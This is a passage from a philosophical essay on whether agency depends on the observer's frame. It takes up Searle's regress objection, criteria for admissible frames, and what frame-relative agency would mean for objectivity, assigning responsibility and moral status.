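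An automatic method would be better still. *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) looks for an algorithm that takes a physical system and identifies the automaton it "naturally" implements, with an emphasis on practical uses. An equivalent algorithm for agency would take a system and return its natural frame. No such method exists yet, and anyone who designed one would have to decide what "natural" means.

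### Does choosing a frame require an agent?

Choosing a frame is itself something that an agent does, which seems to bring back Barandiaran and colleagues' regress of observers.

Searle makes a related objection to the view that the brain is a computer. Suppose a computer multiplies six by eight. We can explain this as repeated addition, the addition as operations on binary numbers, and those operations as printing and erasing zeros and ones. Someone still has to interpret the machine by treating the voltages at the bottom as zeros and ones, even though each step needs less intelligence than the one before. For an ordinary computer, that person is the user, and Searle asks who the user would be for a brain.

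One answer, as with the regress of observers, is that a frame is only a possible description and doesn't need anyone to choose it, just as the bars in Dennett's picture didn't need anyone to see them. Someone who does choose a frame may be an agent relative to that frame or to another.

This answer works only if the rule for admissible frames doesn't refer to anyone's purposes. If a frame is admissible because it is useful, it must be useful to somebody, who seems to be an agent already. A rule based on brevity avoids this problem, and so does one based on well-defined interventions, as long as it depends only on what would happen if a variable changed. Someone who prefers usefulness could reply that the user is an agent relative to a frame that is useful to someone else, but that person's agency would then need a frame too, which starts a regress. Alternatively, they could accept that some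 agents don't depend on a frame. Searle offers a possible example, a person who consciously works through a long division, because he thinks this person really is following its rules, regardless of the observer.

### Objectivity, responsibility and moral status

Kagan and colleagues object in a footnote that the view of Abel's group makes agency a property of perspective and not of the system itself, so that agency could no longer be an objective feature of the system. This is too strong as a general principle, because an objective property doesn't have to be intrinsic. The speed of a train, for example, is objective even though it isn't a property of the train alone.

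The objection has more force against the word "arbitrary". If people may use any frame, they can get any verdict they like, and calling the verdict objective relative to the frame adds very little. Dennett's example of a useless abstract object shows why. His "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. Its location is exact and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but nobody has a reason to care where it is. A verdict about agency has to be more than exact if people are to base anything important on it.

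Kagan and colleagues worry that if we judge agency only by outward performance, we may mistake imitation for agency. We may then wrongly treat a system as a moral agent, hold it responsible for what it does, or regard it as a moral patient, meaning something that others can wrong. They want to look at the mechanism as well as the behaviour. They also deny that systems with the same informational properties must have the same moral status, which may depend on which properties a system has and how many. On that view, a disputed verdict about agency wouldn't settle a system's moral status by itself.

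Relativity would make responsibility harder to assign, but the problem would be manageable. Suppose an automatic heating system shuts down in January and the pipes burst. The controller may look like the source of the action in a frame that includes only the controller, while its designers look like the source in a frame that includes them. Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction allow both descriptions. If the frame is a free choice, the manufacturer will prefer one in which the machine is to blame. The law deals with a similar difficulty over adulthood by setting an age in advance and applying it to everyone. People could set a frame for responsibility in the same way, as long as they did so before they knew who would be blamed.

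Moral status is harder to settle by convention. If harming a creature is wrong, it doesn't seem to become acceptable just because people adopt a different boundary or a stricter test for goals. Someone who believes this and thinks moral status depends on agency has reason to look for a kind of agency that is the same in every admissible frame. If they can't find one, they would have to base moral status on something else, such as the capacity to suffer.

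The kind of relativity Chalmers describes would be less of a threat, although he wasn't writing about ethics. If one computer ran two programs that were each sufficient for a mind, an observer could choose which to study, but both minds would exist, and switching off the computer would affect both.
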